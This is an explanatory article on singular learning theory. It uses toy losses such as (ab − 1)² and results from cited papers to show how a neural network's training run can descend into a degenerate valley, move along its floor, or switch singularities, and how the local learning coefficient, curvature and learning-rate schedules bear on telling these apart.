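# Moving along a degenerate valley or switching singularities: telling the two apart during neural network training

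## Flat directions in the loss and how the learning coefficient measures them

Singular learning theory is the branch of Bayesian statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students developed it over roughly the last two decades. Researchers have recently begun using it to describe how neural networks change during training, partly to work out what has happened when the loss drops. The parameters may have moved further down or along one valley of equivalent solutions, or they may have left that valley for a different kind of solution, and the loss curve can look much the same in both cases.

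### Parameters, loss and flat directions

A neural network computes an output from an input using a long list of adjustable numbers, called its parameters or weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs match the data. The training loss is an average over a finite set of examples, and the population loss is an average over the whole distribution the examples come from. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, starts from random parameters and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

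The loss L(w) can be pictured as the height of the ground at w, a point in d-dimensional parameter space. At a critical point, the slope is zero in every direction. A critical point can be a local minimum, with no lower ground nearby, or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Gradient descent takes small steps where the slope is small, so it moves slowly near both kinds of critical point, often producing a plateau in the loss curve.

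Neural networks have directions in parameter space along which the loss stays constant, unlike the quadratic minimum of textbook statistics, where any step away increases the loss. One source of these flat directions is the ReLU unit, used in many networks, which passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added before the ReLU) while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so every parameter setting lies on a curve of constant loss. Unused units are another source. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes units in a small network whose bias is so negative that they never fire. The weights into such a "dead" unit can change within limits without affecting the loss.

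The rescaling curves exist everywhere, so on their own they would be only a technical nuisance. But in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet points out that different regions of parameter space have different flat directions, because they model the data in qualitatively different ways. A solution with two dead units has more flat directions than a solution with none.

A degenerate valley is a connected set of parameters with equal or nearly equal lowest loss, flat in at least one direction. Its lowest points make up the valley floor. A singularity is a point or set where the loss is stationary and where flat directions keep it from being shaped like an ordinary quadratic bowl. "Degenerate" here means only that some directions are flatter than quadratic.

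### The volume law

Counting flat directions is a crude way to compare singularities, since a direction can be flatter than a parabola without being perfectly flat. Watanabe's theory measures volume instead. Take a local minimum w* and a small ball around it that contains no lower point. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks too, and for the class of losses the theory covers it does so according to a fixed law:

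V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) gave it this form in *The Local Learning Coefficient* by adapting Watanabe's result for a whole model to the neighbourhood of one parameter setting. The integer m is the multiplicity, discussed below, and c is a constant. With m = 1, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the parameters takes λ more bits. A lower LLC means the volume shrinks more slowly and the minimum is more degenerate.

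Three small cases carry most of the intuition.

- **A quadratic bowl.** For L = w₁² + … + w_d², the loss stays within ε inside a ball of radius √ε. The volume of that ball is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2. Each quadratic direction contributes ½.
- **An unused direction.** If L does not depend on some coordinate at all, the low-loss set keeps its full width in that direction however small ε becomes. The contribution is 0.
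- **A quartic direction.** A term w⁴ stays below ε as long as |w| is below ε^(1/4). The contribution is ¼.

When the loss tolerance shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the low-loss set narrows by a factor of 100 along a quadratic direction, by a factor of 10 along a quartic one, and not at all along a flat one. When a dead unit with two incoming weights and a bias comes into use, three directions can change from flat to quadratic, which raises the LLC by 3/2. Chen and colleagues use this count for some of the solutions in their small network.

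When the loss is a sum of terms in separate coordinates, the terms' contributions to the LLC add up. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) works through examples in which different losses have the same LLC. In three dimensions, w₁² + w₂² and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ both have an LLC of 1, but the first has a line of minima and the second has a single minimum. Two checkpoints with the same LLC may therefore be at quite different singularities.

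The learning coefficient λ does not depend on steepness. Replacing w² with 100w² makes the low-loss interval ten times narrower at every tolerance, which changes c but not λ. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin. Measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, do depend on steepness, but they cannot distinguish a quartic direction from a perfectly flat one.

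The LLC also doesn't depend on how the parameters are written, because constant factors in volume don't affect it. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss also preserves the LLC, since it stretches volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed bounds. The ReLU rescaling is such a change, so a run that moves along a rescaling curve keeps the same LLC even if its weights travel a long distance.

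The LLC can change along a valley floor. For example, L = w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both coordinate axes. Near a point on the axis w₁ = 0, away from the origin, the loss behaves like w₁² and the LLC is ½. Near a point on the other axis, also away from the origin, it behaves like w₂⁴ and the LLC is ¼. The LLC therefore halves on a path from the first axis to the second through the origin, while the loss stays at zero. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) treats the whole family of products of this form.

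Multiplicity affects the area of the low-loss region when the two powers are equal. In the example a²b², which Levine (2026) uses in *Math for AI safety*, the valley floor is again a pair of crossing axes, and the area is of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε). The exponent is ½ everywhere on the axes. The extra logarithm comes from the crossing, where the multiplicity m is 2 instead of 1. Multiplicity has a much weaker effect on the area than the exponent does, but it is sometimes the only one of the two that distinguishes a special point.

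The definition applies only to local minima. At a saddle, some neighbouring points have lower loss than w*, so the volume of nearby parameters with loss below L(w*) + ε does not shrink to zero as ε does, and the volume law has no meaning. Most checkpoints from the middle of training are not minima either. For these, researchers sample nearby parameters and report an estimate that can differ from the LLC.

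The other limit is that a low LLC need not mean a simple function, although the literature freely describes the LLC as a measure of complexity. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, f = w⁸ · identity + (1 − w⁸) · table. The learning coefficient is ½ when the data come from the identity function and 1/16 when they come from the table, so the lookup table is the simpler solution by this measure. The LLC depends on how a particular architecture encodes a function.

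### Free energy and the critical sample size

The LLC's role in the theory comes from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior density φ(w) and, after n independent examples, has a posterior density proportional to exp(−n·L_n(w))·φ(w), where L_n is the training loss, here the average negative log-probability of the examples. The posterior mass of a region U is the integral of that expression over U, up to a constant factor that all regions share. The free energy F_n(U) is minus the logarithm of this integral, so regions with lower free energy have higher posterior mass.

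To see where the LLC comes in, suppose that w* is the best point in U. The exponential factor crushes any parameter whose loss exceeds that of w* by much more than 1/n. What remains is roughly the set of parameters within tolerance 1/n, and by the volume law its size is about n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

F_n(U) ≈ n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a bounded term

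The formula requires some technical conditions, including that w* is at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the region. In a regular model λ = d/2, so each parameter adds ½ log n. In a singular model the amount per parameter is usually smaller. The multiplicity matters little because it appears only in the log log n term, and at a million examples log log n is about 2.6 while log n is about 13.8. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) has a counterpart of the formula for reinforcement learning, with regret (how far a policy's reward falls short of the best achievable) in place of the loss.

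Now take two regions, A and B, around different singularities. Write ΔL for the loss of B minus the loss of A, Δλ for the difference in LLC in the same order, and Δc for the difference in the remaining terms, treated as constant. The two regions hold equal posterior mass when

n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0

Chen and colleagues solve this equation for the critical sample size. If Δc is negligible, the equation becomes n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL. When B has the lower loss, the right-hand side is positive only if B also has the higher LLC. In that case, A has more posterior mass when there are few examples, because there are more low-loss parameters around it. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the LLC term only as log n, so B eventually has more mass.

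An invented example shows how abrupt the exchange is. Suppose B's loss is 0.01 lower than A's and its LLC is 3 higher. The critical sample size is then about 2,325. The odds favour A by roughly 16 to 1 at 2,000 examples and B by 27 to 1 at 2,700. If the loss gap were 0.001, the critical sample size would be about 31,000.

If B has lower loss, a lower LLC and a lower constant term, the curves never cross and B holds more mass at every n. If the losses are equal, the region with the lower LLC holds more mass once n is large, and the ratio of its mass to the other's grows as n^|Δλ|. These results rely on a large-n approximation. At small n the bounded terms can determine which region holds more mass, and nobody has a general theory of them. Chen and colleagues approximate them by the effect of the prior alone. For their small network, they can calculate a critical sample size from known losses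 and LLCs and compare it with samples from the posterior.

### Sample size and training time

In a Bayesian phase transition, the region with more posterior mass changes from A to B as n grows. A dynamical transition occurs in a single training run. Chen and colleagues define it as the run being near one critical point at some time and near another later, with no other critical point in between.

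Bayesian transitions and transitions during training have similar definitions and can involve the same critical points, but the processes are very different. The posterior at n = 3,000 is a fresh weighting of the entire parameter space, not a continuation of the posterior at n = 2,000, so its mass can appear in a distant region without passing through the parameters in between. A training run usually has a dataset of fixed size and must move from A to B in small steps. If a region of high loss separates them, the run may never reach B, whatever the posterior does. Chen and colleagues state that neither kind of transition implies the other, and in their network they found a Bayesian transition that they never saw in training.

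They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis for the reverse direction, a conjecture that whenever training passes from A to B, there is also a Bayesian transition from A to B at some sample size. The obvious counterexample would be a training transition in which both the loss and the LLC decrease, because the critical-size equation then has no solution if constant terms are ignored.

No theorem carries the Bayesian results over to gradient descent. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the geometry of the theory predicts what gradient descent selects, and Murfet, in the interview with Filan, said that the step from the Bayesian process to training currently has no rigorous justification. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) give a partial result in *Almost Bayesian*. They argue that for reasonable training settings, the long-run distribution of SGD within a neighbourhood is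 close to a tempered posterior, meaning a posterior with the weight of the loss turned up or down, after accounting for which places the run can reach. This result describes where a run stays late in training, whereas a transition involves leaving a neighbourhood. In another partial result, Larsson models training as gradient descent with uniform random noise and a small learning rate. He derives a candidate for its limiting motion along the valley floor, with a strong pull towards the more degenerate parts, but does not prove that the motion converges to this candidate. He also uses the loss for one fixed dataset, while the free energy formula concerns a growing one, and he leaves the connection between the two open.

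In practice, we observe a training run on a fixed dataset, at a series of checkpoints along one path through parameter space. If the loss drops between two checkpoints, the run may have moved within the same valley or switched to another singularity.

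## Descending into a valley, moving along it, and leaving it: definitions and a worked example

A training run that stays in one valley can lower its loss by descending the valley's side or by moving along a floor that isn't quite level. A loss function with two parameters is enough to show both, as well as a switch to another singularity. It also shows that the boundaries between these events depend on how finely one measures the loss.

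### Definitions

In a descent, the run starts above the valley floor, and its loss falls because it gets closer to the floor. The floor point nearest to the run hardly changes.

A run moves along the valley floor when it stays close to the floor and the nearest point on the floor changes, but the LLC at the nearest point stays the same.

In a switch, the run leaves the neighbourhood of one singularity and settles near another that differs in loss, LLC or both. In the small network that Chen and colleagues studied, two solutions have the same LLC, 8.5, but losses of 0.0618 and 0.0482. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) considers two solutions with comparable training loss but different LLCs. The difference in their free energies then comes mostly from the LLC term, and a switch between them would barely change the training loss.

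A checkpoint's loss is the loss at the nearest point on the valley floor plus the checkpoint's height above that point. A loss curve shows only this sum. Descending into a valley reduces the height, while moving along a tilted floor or switching to a lower one reduces the loss at the nearest floor point.

To separate the two parts, one has to find the valley floor. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019), which already used the term "degenerate valley", describes a method that projects each point of a training path onto its closest minimum, then measures the training loss at ten evenly spaced points on the line between consecutive minima. After the first few epochs (passes through the training data), the loss along these lines stayed close to zero, so the run appeared to be moving within one valley. Ten points can miss a narrow ridge, though, and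 the result depends on how small a loss must be to count as close to zero. The validation loss, measured on held-out examples, varied along the same valley, so a floor that is level for the training loss can slope for the population loss, which defines the LLC.

### A valley in two parameters

The example is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

*Product-Stability* (2026) interprets losses of this type, which depend only on the product of two parameters, as the loss of a two-layer linear network with one neuron. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and here the correct product ab is 1. Every pair (a, b) with the same product gives the same function.

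The slope of L is 2b(ab − 1) in the a direction and 2a(ab − 1) in the b direction. Both are zero at the origin, where the loss is 1, and everywhere on the curve ab = 1, where the loss is 0. The curve has two separate branches, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative.

The origin is a saddle. Along the line a = b, the loss is (a² − 1)², which falls as a moves away from zero. Along a = −b it is (a² + 1)², which rises. The second derivatives in these two directions are −2 and +2.

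The curve ab = 1 is a degenerate valley with an LLC of ½ at every point. Near any point on the curve, we can use u = ab − 1 and position along the curve as coordinates. This change of variables is smooth and invertible because the gradient of u, (b, a), is never zero on the curve. Lau and colleagues proved that such a change preserves the LLC. In the new coordinates the loss is u², so the u direction contributes ½ and the flat direction along the curve contributes nothing.

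The curvature across the valley varies from point to point. On the curve, the matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues 0 and 2(a² + b²), and the second is the curvature across the valley. It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), and it grows without limit further out, so the valley contains minima of every sharpness (the largest eigenvalue) from 4 upwards. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) derives the same eigenvalues, up to a factor of 2, for the loss ½(xy − μ)², and notes that the curvature is larger where the two parameters are less balanced.

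| Point on the floor | Loss | Sharpness | LLC | Half-width of the region with loss below 0.0001 | Half-width with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | ½ | 0.0071 | 0.00071 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 200 | ½ | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |

The low-loss strip is seven times narrower at (10, 0.1), but it shrinks tenfold at both points when the tolerance falls by a factor of 100. The LLC measures only this rate. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (2024) uses the same function to illustrate the shortcomings of sharpness measures, because all points on the curve are global minima and differ only in how the product is split between the parameters.

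Sharpness and the LLC can also diverge in a real network. Hoogland and colleagues tracked both while training a small transformer, a type of network used in language models, to solve regression problems. The LLC estimate and the curvature first rose together. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC estimate kept rising, and the two diverged again later. The curvature measures identified only one of the four boundaries between training stages that the researchers drew from the LLC estimates. These checkpoints were not exact minima, so the comparison is less clean than in the two-parameter case.

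### The three events on the example

Suppose that a run starts at (10, 0.2). The product is 2, so the loss is 1, and the slope is about 20. Gradient descent with very small steps changes almost only the second coordinate and takes the run to a point very near (10, 0.1). This descent to the valley floor covers a distance of about 0.1.

Suppose instead that the run starts at (0.01, 0.01), close to the saddle. The loss again starts at 1, to three decimal places, and falls to 0, this time at (1, 1). The run has left the neighbourhood of one critical point and settled near another with lower loss, so this is a switch.

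The saddle at the origin isn't a singularity in the strict sense because it has no flat direction, and it has no LLC because it isn't a minimum. It still fits Chen and colleagues' definition of a dynamical transition, which requires only critical points. Adding a third layer fixes the first problem. With the loss (abc − 1)², all second derivatives at the origin are zero, so the saddle is degenerate.

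Both runs reduce the loss from about 1 to 0, but at different speeds. If time is measured so that the parameters move at a speed equal to the slope, the run from (10, 0.2) halves its loss in about 0.002 units. The run from the saddle still has a loss above 0.95 after 1.3 units and reaches one half at about 2.1. The plateau before the drop visibly distinguishes the second run, but it is at best suggestive evidence of a saddle, because a run also slows down wherever else the loss surface is nearly flat.

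Now suppose a run moves along the floor from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1). The loss is 0 throughout, so motion along an exactly flat floor cannot explain any drop in loss. Such motion can explain a drop only if the floor has a slope.

In this landscape, a large step can also carry the run from the positive branch of the valley to the negative one. The run then leaves its valley and crosses a region where the loss is at least 1. The definition does not count this as a switch, because the loss, the LLC and the function computed are the same on arrival as before. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a related case, in which SGD noise makes a run hop between valleys of different flatness early in training, before it freezes into one of them. The valleys in its two-valley model differ in curvature and share a common downward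 drift in loss. If they also have equal loss at the bottom, as the shared drift suggests, a hop changes the sharpness but not the loss or the LLC.

### A floor with a slight slope

Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises large parameters and gives the floor a slope. The loss becomes

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)² + (δ/2)(a² + b²)

With δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.050 at (10, 0.1) and 0.001 at (1, 1). Moving from the first point to the second lowers the loss by about 0.049. The product ab stays almost exactly 1 throughout, so the function that the network computes hardly changes. This drop within one valley would look like progress on a loss curve that includes the penalty, but it would not show on a curve that leaves the penalty out.

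The slide is much slower than the escape from the saddle. On the time scale above, half of the 0.049 takes about 340 units, while the escape takes 2.

The sloping floor is lowest where both parameters equal 0.99975, almost exactly at (1, 1). The curvature across the valley is still about 4, but the curvature along the floor has risen from zero to 2δ, or 0.002. The loss is now quadratic in both directions, so the LLC at this minimum is 1. Any amount of weight decay, however small, therefore doubles the LLC from ½ to 1. This happens because the LLC is defined in the limit of zero loss tolerance, where even the slightest slope matters.

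Measurements never reach that limit. To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint w*, researchers draw parameter settings w nearby, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

The sampling strength nβ multiplies the loss, and the localisation strength γ holds the samples close to the checkpoint. The LLC estimate is nβ times the amount by which the samples' average loss exceeds the loss at w*. Hoogland and colleagues compare β to a multiplier on the size of the dataset, so β = 2 would mean learning from each example twice.

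At a minimum, a direction with curvature κ adds

½ · nβκ / (nβκ + γ)

to the estimate. The contribution is close to the full ½ when nβκ is much larger than γ, and close to 0 when it is much smaller. For the sloping valley with γ = 1, the direction across the valley contributes its ½ at every setting below, and the direction along the floor contributes a varying amount.

| nβ | Typical spread of the samples along the floor | LLC estimate at the minimum |
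|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 50,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The figures are based on an exactly quadratic loss, which is a rough approximation in the top row, where the samples range far enough for the valley to bend. The estimate still clearly matches that of a flat floor when nβ is well below about 500, and that of an ordinary bowl when nβ is well above it.

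The values of nβ in use fall on both sides of 500. The default that Lau and colleagues propose, nβ = n/log n, reaches 500 at about 4,200 examples and 72,000 at a million. Hoogland and colleagues used about 22 for their language models. The threshold of 500 is specific to this example and its weight decay, so it doesn't indicate where a transformer's valley floor would start to look curved. But two groups that sampled the same checkpoint, one at 22 and the other at 72,000, could report different LLCs and both be correct at their own scale.

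Weight decay complicates this. The formula above uses whichever loss the experimenter chooses to sample, and Hoogland and colleagues sampled only the prediction error for their language models, without a weight penalty. A slope that comes only from weight decay would then not appear at any nβ, while one that comes from the data would appear once nβ was high enough. Larsson makes a similar choice in his model of noisy training, where he keeps the strength of weight decay fixed while the weight on the loss grows. Under this assumption, weight decay does not change the LLC at any point of the floor and only adds a pull along the floor towards smaller parameters.

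### Dependence on resolution

A valley is a set of parameters with equal or nearly equal lowest loss, so whether the slide is a descent or motion along the valley floor depends on which loss differences count as negligible. If differences of up to 0.05 are negligible, the whole stretch from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) is one floor and the slide is motion along it. If only differences of up to 0.01 are negligible, the floor ends at about a = 4.7, so the run descends from a = 10 to a = 4.7 and then moves along the floor.

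Whether a floor counts as flat depends on distance as well as tolerance. Near the minimum, a step of length 1 along the floor raises the loss by about 0.001, which affects the samples only once nβ reaches about 500. The two ends of the slide differ in loss by 0.049, which starts to affect the sampling probabilities at an nβ of about 20. A floor can therefore be flat near each checkpoint and still slope noticeably over a run.

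The effective LLC changes with resolution when the loss combines a small quadratic term with a larger, flatter one. In the one-parameter loss w⁴ + 0.01w², both terms equal 0.0001 at w = 0.1. For loss tolerances well above this value, the quartic term dominates and the low-loss interval shrinks as it would for an LLC of ¼. For tolerances well below it, the quadratic term dominates and the exponent is ½, the true LLC. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the learning coefficient in terms of zooming in to lower and lower loss, whereas an estimate at a fixed nβ uses only one loss scale.

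The escape from the saddle is much less sensitive to the tolerance, because the saddle lies one unit of loss above the floor and any tolerance well below 1 separates them. Whether a real event is this clear depends on how the gap in loss between the two singularities compares with the smallest difference the measurement can resolve. If the gap is smaller than that difference, and the LLCs differ by less than the estimation error, a switch between the singularities would be indistinguishable from motion along a floor.

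### Valleys that branch

The floor of (ab − 1)² is a smooth curve, and the LLC is the same all along it. A floor can also cross itself, and then the LLC need not be constant along it.

The loss x²y⁴ is the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴ with the variables renamed. Its LLC is ½ on the line x = 0, except at the origin, and ¼ on the line y = 0. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the low-loss strip around (1, 0) is 100 times as wide as the one around (0, 1). In the square of side 2 centered at the origin, the low-loss area at a tolerance of ε is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so the LLC at the origin is ¼.

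A run that goes from (0, 1) to the origin and on to (1, 0) stays on the floor and crosses no barrier. It is still a switch by the definitions above, because motion along the floor requires the LLC to stay the same. A switch therefore needs neither a drop in loss nor a barrier, and showing that two checkpoints lie on one connected floor does not rule out a switch between them.

Larsson derives a pull towards more degenerate parts of the valley floor, which would make such switches tend to go in one direction. In his heuristic calculation for losses of this type, a run moves from the branch with the higher LLC to the branch with the lower one and stays there. If real training behaves the same way, such a switch would lower the LLC without changing the loss.

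For x²y², the earlier example of multiplicity, the LLC is ½ everywhere on the floor, and the multiplicity is 2 only at the crossing. The low-loss area in the same square is 4ε^(1/2)·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), and the factor in brackets is about 7.9 at ε = 10⁻⁶. The definition of a switch doesn't include multiplicity, so a run that passes from one branch to the other counts as moving along the floor.

In both examples the LLC at the crossing is no higher than at the points around it. Larsson proves that for analytic losses, which locally equal their own power series, the LLC at a special point is never above that of nearby floor points, and if the two are equal, the multiplicity at the special point is at least as high. This is because any ball around the special point contains smaller balls around nearby floor points, so it holds at least as much low-loss volume as each of them, and that volume cannot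 shrink faster than theirs.

He also shows that only finitely many combinations of LLC and multiplicity occur on any bounded stretch of floor, so the LLC changes in steps along a floor. It can fall when a run reaches a special point and rise when the run leaves, but it cannot be higher at an isolated point than at the points around it.

The LLC and multiplicity can be the same at special points of the set of functions that a network can compute as at ordinary points, although one would expect the learning coefficient to drop there. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies polynomial neural networks, whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. He proves that, under a condition on the parameters that produce the function, the LLC at a special point is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's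 symmetry group, and the multiplicity is 1. Both values are the same at an ordinary point. The formula gives ½ for the valley of (ab − 1)², where there are two parameters and one rescaling symmetry. A network can therefore reach a different kind of function without a change in its LLC or multiplicity.

### Predictions for each event

Besides loss, LLC and curvature, researchers have used two other quantities to compare checkpoints. One is the distance the weights have travelled, which in the example is about 0.1 for the descent, 1.4 for the escape from the saddle and 9 for the slide along the floor. The other is the susceptibility, which is how much the average of a chosen quantity over parameters near the checkpoint changes in response to a small change in the data.

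The example also illustrates how susceptibilities should behave. Suppose the data change slightly, so that the correct multiplier becomes 1 + h. The samples then gather around the curve ab = 1 + h. The average of ab rises by h wherever the checkpoint was on the floor. The average of a rises by h·b/(a² + b²), which is h/2 at (1, 1) but only h/1,000 at (10, 0.1). A susceptibility that depends on the network's output should therefore stay constant along a floor, while one that depends on individual weights can change by a large factor even though the function is the same.

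The table shows what should happen to these quantities during each event. These predictions come from losses with two parameters, and experiments are needed to test whether they hold for actual networks.

| Quantity | Descent to the floor | Motion along the floor | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Falls, without a plateau if the sides are steep | Constant on a flat floor; falls slowly on a sloping one | Often a plateau followed by a drop; constant if the singularities differ only in LLC |
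| LLC | Same at the nearest floor point, though the estimate may be biased until the run reaches the floor | Same, at a fixed resolution | Usually different; the same if the singularities differ only in loss |
| Curvature | Approaches the value at the floor | Can change by a large factor | Can rise, fall or stay the same |
| Susceptibilities | Settle as the run reaches the floor | Same for quantities that depend on the output; can change for those that depend on single weights | Change if the new solution responds differently to the data |
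| Weight distance | Short if the sides are steep | Can be long | No typical length |

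## How gradient descent behaves inside a degenerate valley

A run rarely reaches the valley floor, because each random batch pushes the parameters in a slightly wrong direction. The size of these pushes depends on the learning rate, the factor that multiplies the slope in every step. Lowering the learning rate can therefore make the loss drop sharply while the run stays in the same valley.

### Bouncing between the walls

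*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a loss with two parameters to separate floor and height:

ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½·a(y)·x²

Let the valley floor be the line x = 0, with c(y) the loss along it and a(y) the curvature of the walls. Suppose the learning rate is η and each estimate of the slope across the valley has a random error of variance σ². For small η, x fluctuates around zero with a variance of about ησ²/(2a), so the average height above the floor is about ησ²/4. This height doesn't depend on the curvature, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts it to about a tenth.

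In a valley with many quadratic directions and the same noise in each, every direction adds ησ²/4 to the average height of the loss above the valley floor. Each also adds ½ to the LLC, so the total height is the LLC times ησ²/2. When the learning rate falls, the loss in a valley with a high LLC can therefore drop a lot without any change in the LLC.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains a common schedule for training language models by picturing the loss landscape as a valley with steep sides and a river along the bottom. After a short warmup, the learning rate stays high for most of the run and then decays quickly. The loss falls slowly while the rate is high and sharply during the decay. In this account, the high rate makes the parameters bounce between the valley walls while moving quickly downstream, and the decay then brings them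 down to the river.

In their definition of a river valley, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction of the Hessian. Every other direction must be clearly steeper, the river must turn slowly, and the slope along it must never be zero. Under these conditions, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps) quickly approaches the river and then follows it. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η moves about as far in t steps as gradient flow does in time ηt.

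The theorem for SGD also assumes that the river is straight and that noise acts only across it. It gives an expected height of (d − 1)ησ²/2 for d parameters. The direct calculation above gives half of that, but both are proportional to the learning rate η. As the learning rate decays, the height shrinks with it, and the run continues downstream more slowly.

The slope along the river never vanishes, so no point on it is a critical point, and a training run can follow it without coming near a singularity. The theorems also assume only one nearly flat direction, so as stated they do not cover networks with dead units or rescaling symmetries, which have many.

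To explain why river valleys might arise, Wen and colleagues use a toy language in which each sentence pairs a city with the name of a resident. The model is a table of scores that are converted into a probability for each name in each city. At the minimum, the sharpness of a city's share of the loss, summed over all directions, is 1 − ΣP², where P is the probability of each name in that city. The total is 0.18 for a city where 90% of residents have one name and 10% another, and 0.66 for a 30/40/30 split. The valley's flat directions therefore come from predictable cities, and its steep walls come from unpredictable ones. With 1,800 cities of each type and ten names, training reproduced the slow improvement and the sharp drop.

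This toy model is informative because its loss is convex in the scores, so its minima form one connected valley. The sharp drop must happen within that valley, since there is no other to switch to.

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters on sentences from the toy language. Decaying the learning rate helped more on the less predictable cities, with a rank correlation of 0.388 between the gain and the city's entropy. On the predictable cities, the decayed model had a higher loss than the model trained at a constant rate, although its overall loss was lower. The correlation is moderate, but the higher loss on the predictable cities fits the river account.

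To look at the landscape more directly, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on web text at a constant learning rate. They measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens (the word pieces a language model reads). The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the checkpoints lay on opposite walls of the valley. They then restarted from the first checkpoint with a decaying learning rate, and the loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the new endpoint.

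Other groups found similar shapes. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reproduced both results in models other than transformers and found that sharpness tends to rise during the decay, so a rise in curvature during a drop in loss doesn't prove that the network switched singularities. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plotted two-dimensional slices of the loss, which showed a clear valley at the start of the decay and only a basin at the end. But all of these plots cover one or two directions out of millions, and even a path without a barrier can connect points with different LLCs.

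Wen and colleagues' largest experiments trained four models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their theory implies that the decay phase also makes progress downstream, so they raised the learning rate again after each decay and continued from the decayed checkpoint. The validation loss was within 0.006 of the loss from separate runs, each with a gradually falling rate tuned for its token budget. This is good evidence for the schedule, but it supports the geometry less strongly because the runs used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, while the theorems concern SGD. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) also reports that a bound from the theory of learning rates predicts the same drops, and suggests that the river may simply be part of a long convex valley.

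If the loss drops at a scheduled cut in the learning rate, the natural first explanation is that the run has moved closer to the valley floor. The run may also have made more progress in the slow phase before the drop than the loss curve shows, which *Through the River* (2025) lists as a practical drawback of the schedule. One test is to raise the learning rate again. Most of the drop should reverse if it came from reduced bouncing, whereas a run that has found a better solution should keep most of its gain.

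### Drift along the floor

Noise also moves a run along the floor. Larsson credits several groups, including Blanc and colleagues (2020) and Damian and colleagues (2021), with observing that SGD is biased towards flat minima. Li and colleagues (2022) then proved a version of this for smooth floors where the loss rises quadratically in every direction across the floor. At learning rate η, the drift becomes visible only over about 1/η² steps, while a descent takes about 1/η steps when the curvature is near 1. With η = 0.001, the drift takes about a million steps and the descent about a thousand.

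*Learning the identity* (2026) finds this drift in the valley of (ab − 1)² when the training labels are noisy. Gradient flow stops wherever it reaches the curve ab = 1, but SGD continues along it and settles at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The average squared gradient along the curve is proportional to a² + b², which is smallest at these two points.

When the loss depends only on the product ab, a gradient step subtracts ηgb from a and ηga from b, where g is the batch's slope with respect to the product. Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g². On the valley floor, g averages zero but g² does not, so noisy steps make the parameters drift gradually along the floor toward points where a and b have equal magnitude. If the labels have no noise, g is zero for every example on the floor and the parameters don't move.

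Suppose the inputs and label errors both have variance 1, each batch is a single example, and η is 0.001. A run starting from (10, 0.1) then takes about a million steps to reduce a² − b² from 100 to 1, while its average height above the valley floor falls from about 0.14 to about 0.002. Noise keeps the run above the floor, so moving along the valley can lower its loss even though the floor is level. Slow improvement at a constant learning rate may therefore be drift towards a flatter part of the same valley, with the LLC staying at ½.

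### Slow progress near degenerate points

Degenerate directions also slow descent. Gradient flow on w² takes 4.6 units of time to reduce the loss from 1 to 10⁻⁸, while on w⁴ it takes about 1,250. A long period of slow improvement can therefore be an ordinary descent into a degenerate minimum.

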